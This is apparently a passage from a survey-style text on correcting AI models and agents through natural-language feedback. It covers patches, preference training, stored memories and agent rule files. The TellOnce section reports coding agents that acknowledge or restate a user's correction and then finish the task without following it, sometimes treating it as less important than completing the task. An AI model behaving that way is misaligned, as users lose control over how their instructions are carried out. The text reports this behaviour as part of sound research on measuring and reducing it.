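The concession seems reasonable for animals, because the teacher has just compared a seahorse with a horse and the difference is obvious. But in the studies of film reviews and news sentences, explanations took about twice as long as labels, so corrections in harder domains may take longer than the reviewer assumed.

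Another reviewer worried about the number of clusters. People like films for many different reasons, so a film recommender might need a great many clusters, and m² mistakes could be prohibitive. The authors answered that their method works even with infinitely many features. The reviewer replied that they hadn't shown how the number of clusters behaves in that setting, and this remains the weak point. If every thousand cases add one new cluster, a million cases add a thousand clusters, and the bound then permits a million mistakes, one for every case. The number of questions stays bounded only if new cases eventually stop adding clusters.

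The theorems also assume that the learner can tell whether a feature is true of any case. Suppose the teacher says "lives in water", but the learner's detector responds to any photograph with water in it. The rule for horses would then exclude every horse photographed by a river. The robust algorithms can tolerate a limited number of exceptions, but this single misunderstanding could create a new one with each such photograph and eventually exceed any fixed limit.

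## Correcting a trained model with a sentence

The learner in the animal example kept its rules in a list, so it was obvious where to put a correction such as "lives in water". A neural network has no such list, and a person who notices a recurring mistake can't look up the weights responsible. The usual remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means collecting more labelled examples and training the network further on them.

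Telling the model what is wrong would be quicker, but the model then has to work out which inputs the correction covers and what should change on them. "Don't use emojis in emails to my boss" makes the change clear, but the user may later ask for "a note to Karen" without mentioning that Karen is the boss. "Food matters more than service" applies to most restaurant reviews but doesn't specify how much any verdict should change.

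### Patches with a condition and a consequence

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) assigns the two problems to different parts of the model. Each correction, or *patch*, has the form "If c, then q", where c is a condition and q a consequence. For example, if a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative misclassifies those that use "bomb" as praise, a developer could write, "If food is described as bomb, then food is good."

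One part of the model, the *gating head*, reads the review x with the condition and estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds. Another part, the *interpreter head*, reads the review with the consequence and makes a new prediction, I(x, q). If f(x) is the original model's prediction, the patched prediction is

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x).

The table applies this to three reviews, using invented probabilities. Every figure except the gate's estimate is the probability that the review is positive.

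| Review | Original model | Gate | Interpreter | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tacos were the bomb" | 30% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" | 10% | 2% | 90% | 12% |
| "The food was bomb, but the waiter was rude all evening" | 15% | 95% | 40% | 39% |

The interpreter's prediction for the second review is badly wrong because it is conditioned on the food being good, but the gate's 2% estimate gives that prediction almost no weight. If the estimate were 60%, the patched model would give the bomb-scare review a 58% chance of being positive.

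In the third review the condition does hold, but the interpreter still has to weigh good food against bad service. An *override patch*, such as "If food is good, then label is positive", skips the interpreter and sets the label directly. With the same gate estimate, the third review would come out 96% positive.

Both heads need training before anyone writes a real patch. Murty and colleagues generated artificial reviews from templates and paired them with patches that did or didn't apply. A model could do well on such data by learning that "yummy" is positive and ignoring the patch, so they replaced the informative words with invented ones like "wug" and "zubin". The meaning of "wug" changed between examples, so the model could get it only from the patch. Without this step, accuracy on tests where the patch mattered fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

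After that, developers can add, edit or delete patches without retraining. If there are several patches, the system applies only the one with the highest gate estimate, so it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with another patch about food.

### What a few patches achieved

For each test, the researchers read 10 to 20 of the model's errors and wrote patches to fix them. They also fine-tuned the original model on labelled examples to see how many it took to match the patches. The sentences about couples test the same skill as the marriage task in the BabbleLabble experiments.

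| Test | Patches | Original score | Patched score | Labelled examples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars | 2 | 93.1% | 94.5% | over 100 |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 6 | 89.1% | 93.2% | 16 |
| Whether a sentence describes a married couple | 7 | 65.5 (F1) | 72.9 (F1) | over 100 |

Fine-tuning on sixteen labels was enough for the model to learn the slang, but as it saw more examples, it did worse on sentences that use the same words in their ordinary sense, such as "The manager was a dope". The patched model got all of those sentences right.

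The results for couples give less reason to trust the gate. All seven patches together raised the F1 score by 7.4 points, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone, one of them to 49.4. The gate's estimates were often too high, so a lone patch was applied to many sentences it didn't fit. With all seven available, the gate usually ranked them correctly, so a better-fitting patch was applied. Even then, the chosen patch's condition held in only 42.9% of the sentences where patching changed the prediction. A developer who added the patches one by one and tested each would probably have discarded most of them.

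### Describing the error and leaving the remedy to the data

Someone writing a patch has to know the right answer and express it as a rule. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asks people only to describe where the model goes wrong. Its interface shows one category of image at a time, with the images the model classified correctly next to those it got wrong. The person then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

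CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a text matches an image, then scores every image against the phrase. Images that score above a threshold count as having the feature. The person sees the resulting split, with a score for how well it separates errors from correct answers, and can try other wording. "Red square" might work where "red" fails, because CLIP's scores don't always match what a person means by a word.

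The system uses the accepted phrase to split the training images of that category into two groups, D₁ and D₂. It then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise

max( average loss on D₁, average loss on D₂ ).

A classifier that relies on the background can do well on one group but not on both, so this objective pushes it to use something else. The sentence determines only where the correction applies, since the correct answers come from the labels already in the training data.

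Lee and colleagues tested this on two image collections with 26 people who weren't machine-learning experts. One collection contained water birds and land birds, usually in front of the matching background. The other contained faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the misleading signal. People spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each collection. The table compares their results with those of ordinary training and of a method that needs the background or gender marked on every training image.

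| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Faces, worst group | Faces, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| A phrase from the average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| A mark on every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

A few minutes of work recovered most of the benefit of marking every image for the faces, but for the birds the gain was small and overall accuracy fell by twelve points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the phrase from each participant that produced the best result for the worst group. In practice, nobody could pick that phrase without images already marked by group.

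The researchers also used the tool themselves on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and found 31 previously unreported weaknesses. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

Clarify would not have helped with the tank photographs, because the classifier made no mistakes on them for a person to describe. The method needs some exceptions to the misleading pattern, even if they are rare.

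### When a correction spreads too far

A chatbot writes free text, so a correction has no short list of labels to change. The easiest approach is to put the user's sentence in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that this leads to *overgeneralization*, where the model applies a correction to cases outside its scope. For example, if a user asks for no emojis in emails to their boss, the model may also drop them from messages to friends.

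Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness. If every training example is an email to the boss without emojis, "never use emojis" fits the examples as well as the user's narrower rule about emails to the boss. Only an example outside the narrower rule's scope can distinguish the two.

Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO, has a language model write such examples. (The name stands for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization.) For the emoji request, it would work roughly like this:

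1. OpenAI's model GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might matter, such as workplace messages. For each category it writes *in-scope* prompts, such as "Email my boss to say the report will be late."
2. GPT-4 also writes *near-scope* prompts, which resemble these but should get the same answer as before. "Email my sister about her new boss" is one possibility.
3. The system adds *out-of-scope* prompts from an existing collection, on subjects such as relativity or the Haitian revolution.
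4. The chatbot answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback. It then sees the feedback and revises its in-scope answers.

Each in-scope prompt now has a preferred answer y⁺, the revision, and a rejected answer y⁻, the original. The near-scope and out-of-scope prompts have only their original answers, which the chatbot should keep giving. Training minimises

L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope),

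where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of leaving other behaviour alone.

The first term is the loss from *direct preference optimization*, a standard way to train on pairs of answers. Write π₀ for the original model's probability of an answer, π for the new model's, and σ for the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

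The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the revised email twice as likely and the original half as likely, the difference in brackets is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. The other two terms are ordinary fine-tuning losses, −log π(y), which stay low as long as the new model gives its old answers a high probability.

Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, which kept the model's whole probability distribution over next words the same outside the feedback's scope. This made the model considerably worse at following the feedback within that scope, so it seems useful to allow some change outside it.

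### One hundred pieces of feedback

The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback, had GPT-4 write another 50, and used them to correct a small open model, Mistral 7B. They compared each new answer with the uncorrected model's answer to the same prompt. In the table, the first score measures how much better the new answers followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much the answers changed, in either direction, where the feedback didn't apply.

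| Method | Improvement in scope | Change outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers from outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference training on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

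On prompts where the feedback applied, C3PO produced about a sixth less improvement than putting the feedback in the prompt. Stephan and colleagues report a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but the reduction appears larger in their table, where the fall from 0.503 to 0.150 is about 70%. The other methods that reduced unwanted changes lost more of the wanted ones than C3PO did.

People rarely make just one correction. C3PO stores each correction as a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, and the researchers tried adding the adjustments for two corrections together. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed both corrections about as well as separate models had, and its other behavior changed no more than theirs. This is promising for users with two corrections, but it is little evidence that the method would work with fifty.

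### Who draws the boundary

The user supplies one sentence, and GPT-4 determines which cases the sentence covers. The emoji request leaves many cases open, such as a chat message to the boss, an email to the whole team with the boss copied, or a birthday greeting. GPT-4 may misclassify any of these, and the user never sees the prompts it wrote.

The test scores can't reveal such errors. The near-scope and in-scope test prompts came from the same generated categories as the training prompts, and GPT-4 also graded the answers for most of the feedback. The scores therefore measure how well the chatbot learned GPT-4's boundary, which may differ from the user's. A misplaced boundary could do more damage with C3PO than with prompting. If GPT-4 includes chat messages to the boss among the near-scope prompts, C3PO trains the chatbot to keep using emojis in them.

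The feedback in these experiments at least named its own condition. Real users often react to a single answer without indicating whether they want the same thing next time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present a method called SLIFT for learning from such messages. A language model splits each message into separate remarks and compares every remark with the original request:

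- A *Fix* is something every fully valid answer to the request must have, such as a correct fact.
- A *Spec* is a compatible extra that a valid answer could lack, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
- A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving that answer. An unrelated request for a poem is an example.

Only Fixes change the chatbot's default behaviour. As in C3PO, the training objective penalises moving away from the original model. Nulls change nothing, and Specs go to a second component, which reads the request and the default answer and outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with instructions for a revision.

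The model Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of remarks from real conversations as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. If that classification is roughly right, a system that turned every remark into a general rule would be wrong about four times in five.

The second component also had to learn when not to revise. With a larger model, Ministral 3 14B, SLIFT scored 69.7% on a test of following precise instructions. When the researchers trained the second component only on examples that needed revision, the score dropped to 57.6%, below the 67.3% the model scored without that component.

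Simulated users can make such methods look easier to train than they are. An AI annotator judged feedback fully usable (relevant, specific, diagnostic and actionable) in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% with real users.

### How current models handle scope

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey how AI systems use feedback in words. They warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow all of them, including incorrect ones. They also point out that the field has no formal guarantees. A chatbot that learns from free-form comments has nothing like the mistake bounds that exist for discriminative features.

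The most direct recent measurements of scope come from chatbots that store a user's preferences and include them in the prompt for every conversation, so the model must decide each time whether they apply. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax official. Each imaginary user had five stored preferences, for example for bold formatting, a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo". Three annotators had to agree on whether each preference suited each message. The table shows how often models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences, first with a standard prompt and then with an instruction to use only appropriate ones.

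| Model | Suitable, standard prompt | Unsuitable, standard prompt | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Emojis and nicknames were among the hardest preferences to suppress. The extra instruction helped a great deal, which suggests that much of the problem was that the models used whatever was in memory by default. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

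It is less clear how well models judge scope when that is their only task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that people correctly dismissed irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while language models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, and more capable base models did worse. But in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) report that newer models scored 72% to 81% on an English translation of the same benchmark's explicitly stated preferences. They also merged the benchmark's three answers into two, "apply" and "suppress", which may have made the task easier.

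Jang and colleagues then found that models that could identify unsuitable preferences often still used them when writing. On the BenchPreS messages, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences when asked only for labels. When asked to write the message, it used them, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

To find out why, the researchers measured a decision score for each preference,

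s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress),

which is positive when the model leans towards applying it. They compared prompts that asked only for the labels with prompts that asked for the labels and then a written answer. Announcing the written answer was enough to raise the scores, even though the researchers took the measurement before the model wrote anything. Announcing a trivial second task, such as repeating a fixed phrase, had no such effect.

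Suppose an unsuitable preference has a score of −2 and a suitable one a score of 2. A shift of 3, about the size measured for the smallest model on these messages, raises the scores to 1 and 5. The model still ranks the suitable preference higher, but now applies both. Across nearly all the models and data sets, the scores rose while the models' ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones stayed about the same.

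A shift like this is easy to undo by subtracting a constant from every score, although people must first label some cases so that the system can estimate the constant. This correction raised the smallest model's accuracy on unsuitable preferences from 15% to 71%. The other remedy is to have the model label the preferences in a separate call, then give it those labels when it writes. This resembles Murty and colleagues' separate gate, except that the same model does both jobs. With these labels, Gemma's leakage on the formal messages fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and Gemma followed suitable preferences as well as before. On the translated benchmark, where the model had labelled only 74% of the irrelevant preferences correctly, leakage fell less, from 8.30 to 5.23.

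## Corrections that an agent stores as rules

An *agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. It has to follow a remembered preference throughout the task, whereas a chatbot applies one to a single message at a time. Programmers who use coding agents often write their preferences in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. Because the rules are in this file and the model is unchanged, a person can read, edit or delete them.

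A written rule should save the user from repeating a correction, as long as the agent follows it. *ZORO* (2026), a study of a tool that helps coding agents follow rules, found that nine participants came to think less about the wording of each prompt and more about which rules should govern the agent's plans. They could write a rule once instead of repeating a prompt in every session.

### Having a rule and following it

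Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often agents do so. They extracted 142 cases in which a coding agent had gone against a user's correction, using 32 transcripts of one person's work over about two months. They turned 19 of these cases, all repeated complaints, into test tasks and removed the preference from each task's wording. They wrote 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debug files before finishing. The memories and rules given to the agents came only from the other 123 cases.

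Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during execution | 70.1% |

Mem0's result could be partly due to failures to retrieve the right memory. But retrieval can't explain why the agents still failed 45% of the checks when all 29 rules were in the prompt. Irrelevant rules don't seem to have distracted them either, because removing those rules changed only one or two of about 174 verdicts. The agents often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in their plans, and then finished without acting on it. Sometimes they treated it as less important than completing the task. Zhou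 and colleagues call this the *access–compliance gap*.

The last setup gave the rules explicit conditions and also checked the agent's work against them, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the 16-point gain. The percentages also reflect one person's preferences.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether agents understood a rule and whether they carried it out. Agents watched a video demonstrating an arbitrary rule, such as which cards to put in a box, and answered a multiple-choice question about it before acting. On computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly but completed 57.7% of the matching runs. With a simulated robot, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Much of the gap may come from the difficulty of the tasks, especially with the robot, because an agent can fail a long task for reasons unrelated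 to the rule. Even so, asking an agent to identify a rule is a poor test of whether it will carry the rule out.

Instruction files in real software projects have a similar problem. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check agents' code changes against 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, which makes extreme results likely. Among instructions that applied to at least five changes, though, agents still followed 86.2% always or never. A developer who checks a few rules and finds them all obeyed therefore learns little about the rest.

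About three in ten of the scripts the researchers inspected did not implement their instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example as the requirement, for instance by demanding the exact filename the developer had used to illustrate a naming convention. Such errors would make some instructions look ignored when the agent had followed them.

### From a correction to a check

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, turns a correction into a rule and, where possible, an automatic check:

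1. **Detect the correction.** A language model decides whether a message might contain something worth remembering. It leans towards "yes", since later steps can still reject the message.
2. **Extract the rule.** The system uses the recent conversation to work out the behaviour the user wants, its scope, and any conditions and exceptions. Exact quotations from the user must support the result. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project.
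3. **Reconcile it with existing rules.** The system may reuse, revise or replace an old rule, or add a new one. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
4. **Compile a check.** Ordinary code can enforce a simple rule such as a word limit, while a language model judges rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but the system can't check it reliably, the agent still sees it as guidance. If the meaning remains ambiguous, the rule stays inactive and the agent never sees it.
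5. **Validate the check.** The system generates three to nine cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The check goes into use only if the two sets of labels agree and the check itself gets every case right.

In later tasks, TellOnce puts the relevant rules in the prompt and can run checks before an action, after a file changes and before the agent replies. It can block an action or request a revision, up to three times per user message.

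Suppose a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." One file has a comment explaining that the program retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. An agent that rewords the comment but keeps the reason passes the check. An agent that keeps the retry but deletes the reason fails, and TellOnce can prompt it to restore the explanation. If the system has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance but doesn't trigger a revision.

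The agent doesn't ask the user what an ambiguous correction meant at any of these steps. Leaving the rule inactive keeps the agent from acting on a misreading, but the user will probably have to make the correction again.

### Results on later tasks

To test the whole system, Zhou and colleagues used language models to simulate three users, each with a hidden list of preferences. These users corrected the agents during learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where agents work with files that change over time, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table shows how often a response violated at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, which organises memories around a profile of the user, was the best of the three rival systems.

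| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The agents completed the tasks about as well as they did with the other systems. But Luna still committed a violation on about a third of the ClawArena questions, and the user might have to repeat a correction each time.

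Checking accounted for only part of the improvement. When Luna received all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, with no checks, its violation rate on ClawArena was 54.6%, 19 points below PGMem's. Showing only the relevant rules reduced it to 49.8%, and adding checks and revisions reduced it to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, the plain-text rules reduced Luna's violation rate to 16.8%, which left little for the checks to fix.

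Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, also found that the form of a stored correction matters. In each of their 71 scenarios, a user corrects an agent's work on one company, and the agent is then tested on another. Compliance was 55% when the system retrieved passages from old sessions and 95% when it rewrote the corrections as short commands and inserted each one at the step where it applied. In an intermediate version, agents reliably followed commands derived from their own past mistakes but often ignored the user's corrections, which the system had left in their original wording.

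Timing matters partly because the relevant rule can be hard to find. A search for similar text may match a question about revenue with a correction about revenue, but a question about "Beta Inc." doesn't resemble a request to write "USD" next to amounts. Vahdat and Vaezipoor therefore insert general formatting rules at the start. They also warn that applying a rule to the wrong case can leave the agent worse off than having no memory. Each of their scenarios began with an empty memory, so the scenarios don't test what happens as unrelated rules accumulate.

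### Simulated users and growing libraries

The simulated users are the main weakness of the TellOnce results. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation procedure with 790 moments from the real work of five AI researchers. The procedure predicted well when a researcher would object (an F1 score of 0.906), but its correction expressed the researcher's actual preference only 66.8% of the time. In the main experiment, one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules and judged the violations, so it may understand its own corrections better than it would a real person's. Simulated feedback also tends to be easier to use than real feedback, as it was in the SLIFT experiments.

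The simulated users also had fixed preferences, whereas real users change their minds. Zhou and colleagues tested rule updates separately on 16 real corrections, and TellOnce made the right change to the right rule in 13.

Many rules can't be checked automatically. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly declined to write checks for 19 that it couldn't judge from the available evidence, and produced fully validated checks for 8 of the other 12. Without a validated check, compliance depends on the agent following the rule's text. As the library grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. A user who has made hundreds of corrections may therefore have to repeat some of them because the system overlooks the stored rules.

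### Rules that are too broad or too particular

One correction rarely shows how broadly a rule should apply. A written rule can be too broad, just as fine-tuning on a correction can cause overgeneralization, or so specific that it never applies again. Two systems use additional cases to choose between possible rules.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) tests each rule change on labelled examples that the rule-writing model hasn't seen. In the main experiment, a language model writes search patterns to find personal information in court decisions, then proposes repairs based on the patterns' errors. RuleChef keeps a repair only if the F1 score on the held-out examples doesn't fall or precision, the share of matches that are correct, improves.

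Without this test, repeated repairs lowered the F1 score for items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, from 74.2 to 63.2, because the new patterns fitted the errors they were meant to fix too closely. With the test, the score rose to 83.5. For items defined by meaning, such as people and places, the score was 38.2 without the test and 44.4 with it.

The test can't detect a problem that the held-out examples don't contain. A pattern for quantities matched only two passages there, both correctly, but on new text it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. When rules conflict, RuleChef ranks them by the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of precision that allows for small samples. At the usual 95% confidence level, this bound is 34% for a rule that was right in 2 of 2 cases and 89% for one that was right in 95 of 100.

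A person who notices such an error can correct it directly. The researchers wrote one sentence telling the system that number/number patterns like 1432/03 are case numbers, and the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The score for a category they hadn't commented on fell by 2.7 points, but results vary by about three points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead favour a short set of rules that corrects many failures. Their agents answer questions by using software tools. One agent asked a genealogy tool directly for a medieval prince's maternal grandfather and got no data. A language model compared this attempt with a correct one and produced the rule that an agent should resolve the intermediate relationships first, here by finding the mother and then her father.

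This process generates many overlapping rules. RIMRULE then tries deleting each one, or extending it from a single tool to a category of tools, and makes the change if it lowers

α · (total length of the rules) − [ k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n) ].

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number the rules correct, and α is the weight given to length. Suppose the rules correct 80 of 100 failures and α is 0.3, so a rule six symbols long adds 1.8 to the formula's value. If deleting that rule leaves 79 failures corrected, the second part of the formula rises by 1.4, which is less than 1.8, so RIMRULE deletes the rule. If only 78 remain corrected, the second part rises by 2.7 and RIMRULE keeps the rule.

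On one benchmark, this reduced 72 rules to 67 and raised accuracy from 27.6% to 31.1%. On another, it reduced 151 rules to 121 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.6%. Asking a language model to merge the rules instead lowered accuracy to 27.5% and 52.1%. For tools that the agents hadn't used in training, accuracy rose by only about one point.

The formula assumes that the rules already correct most of the failures. If they correct less than half, correcting even fewer would lower the second part of the formula, so deleting a useful rule could look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues report that this doesn't happen in practice because the process starts with a set of rules that works well. The formula also scores a rule by how many recorded failures it corrects. This is a more serious problem for personal corrections, because a user may care most about a rule that rarely applies, such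 as never deleting a certain database.

Both methods also need cases with known right answers. RuleChef had 1,000 labelled passages, and RIMRULE had a correct solution for every failure. A user who tells an agent not to add dependencies provides no such cases. TellOnce's generated cases are a partial substitute, because they test whether a check matches the system's interpretation of the rule, but not whether that interpretation is what the user meant.

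### Stored lessons that do harm

Many agents also write rules for themselves, drawing lessons from their own successes and failures. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken lesson could return after it is deleted. When an agent acts on the lesson, the system stores a record of what it did, and the agent may later draw the same lesson from that record. The paper calls this *error reproduction*.

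Their alternative keeps the records of past tasks and their outcomes but not the lessons. For each new task, the system retrieves similar records and either shows them to the agent or uses them to write guidance that it discards afterwards. Across three models and three sets of simulated tasks (housework, shopping and science), agents using this method succeeded 59.9% of the time on average. The average was 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both. Agents with no memory averaged about 41%, so stored lessons usually helped, but less than the records they came from.

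The most direct comparison used the same method for writing guidance and varied only whether the system stored that guidance or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four cases. The difference was largest for the model Llama-4-Scout on housework tasks, where its success rate was 54.7% with discarded guidance, 26.7% with stored guidance, and 29.3% with no memory.

The reason storage does harm is less certain. In a separate test on 30 tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The immediate effect of wrong lessons was therefore small, about one fewer task completed than with no lessons. Lessons descended from flawed ones were more often flawed themselves, by up to 55 percentage points, which would fit error reproduction. However, Wang and colleagues counted a lesson as flawed if agents that retrieved it succeeded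 less often, so some lessons may have been counted as flawed because they came up on harder tasks.

Reviewing lessons before storing them had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, having another model approve each lesson raised the success rate of a system that stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the system that normally discards lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

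These findings don't imply that agents should discard users' corrections too. A user's correction is direct evidence of what the user wants, whereas a lesson an agent draws from its own work is a guess about what caused the outcome. In the TellOnce diagnostic, written rules worked better than retrieved memories of past corrections, and in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's experiments agents often ignored corrections left in their original wording. The system can still misjudge a correction's scope, so it helps that TellOnce stores the user's words with each rule, where a later correction can be compared with them.

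## Asking experts for rules where models disagree

A research project that wants language models to label a million texts can look for unclear cases beforehand and ask its experts about them, whereas a user usually corrects an agent just after seeing it make a mistake. Such projects rely on a *codebook*, a written set of label definitions and decision rules for human or AI annotators. A good codebook can take months to write.

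*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had the same two experts improve a codebook in three ways: by editing proposed rules, by answering questions about rules, and by judging single cases and giving reasons. The study is therefore close to a direct test of which kind of answer makes the best use of an expert's time.

The texts were tutors' remarks in online mathematics lessons. The codebook defined 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or praising a result, plus a thirtieth label for remarks that fitted none of them. The experts, two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates, had a first version in January 2026. Until July they labelled more remarks, argued over their disagreements and revised the definitions. The researchers then had an early codebook, a mature one, and 4,032 remarks with agreed labels to test against.

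### Measuring disagreement

Six models from six companies used the early codebook to label 6,595 other remarks that the experts had never seen. For each remark, the researchers calculated the *vote entropy*,

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n, summed over the labels,

where p is the share of models that chose a label and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label.

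Suppose three models label a remark "restating", two "revoicing" and one "giving a hint". The entropy of these votes is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46, and dividing by log₂ 6, or 2.58, gives a score of 0.56. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, because the measure rises with the variety of labels as well as how evenly the votes are split. If five models agree and one differs, the score is 0.25.

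Vote entropy comes from query by committee. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996) used it to choose which examples people should label. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999) later reported that vote entropy averaged 0.25 for words their program tagged correctly and 0.66 for words it got wrong.

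In that work, the person's label went directly into the classifier's training data. He and colleagues instead treat a split vote as a possible sign of a fault in the codebook, such as a missing rule or an unclear boundary. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) had already used disagreement among crowd workers to find ambiguous concepts and sharpen label definitions. They argued that incomplete guidelines lead people to interpret the same concept differently, so screening out "poor" workers doesn't solve the problem and can penalise honest ones.

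This works only if the models differ. The researchers first tried to get variety by prompting models to imitate each expert, using material such as the expert's dissertation. This changed the labels less than switching to another company's model did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.68 to 0.90 between different personas on the same model, and 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona.

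Averaging the entropy over all the votes for a label shows which labels cause the most disagreement. The average was lowest, at 0.19, for telling a student that an answer is correct, and highest, at 0.64, for revoicing.

### Edits, answers and explained verdicts

For the editing task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the contested remarks for each label, along with the six models' reasons, and proposed a new codebook entry. The experts could accept, reject or rewrite each part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts favoured, so its proposals were guesses for them to check.

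For the question task, the same model looked for recurring confusions among the contested remarks and wrote six questions about each label:

- what the move essentially is
- what must be present for the label to apply
- what looks similar but doesn't count
- where the boundary with a neighbouring label lies
- what to do when a remark makes several moves at once
- how to treat unusual cases

One question might be how to distinguish an explanation of why a rule holds from a walkthrough of its steps. The experts saw the codebook entry but not the transcripts while they answered.

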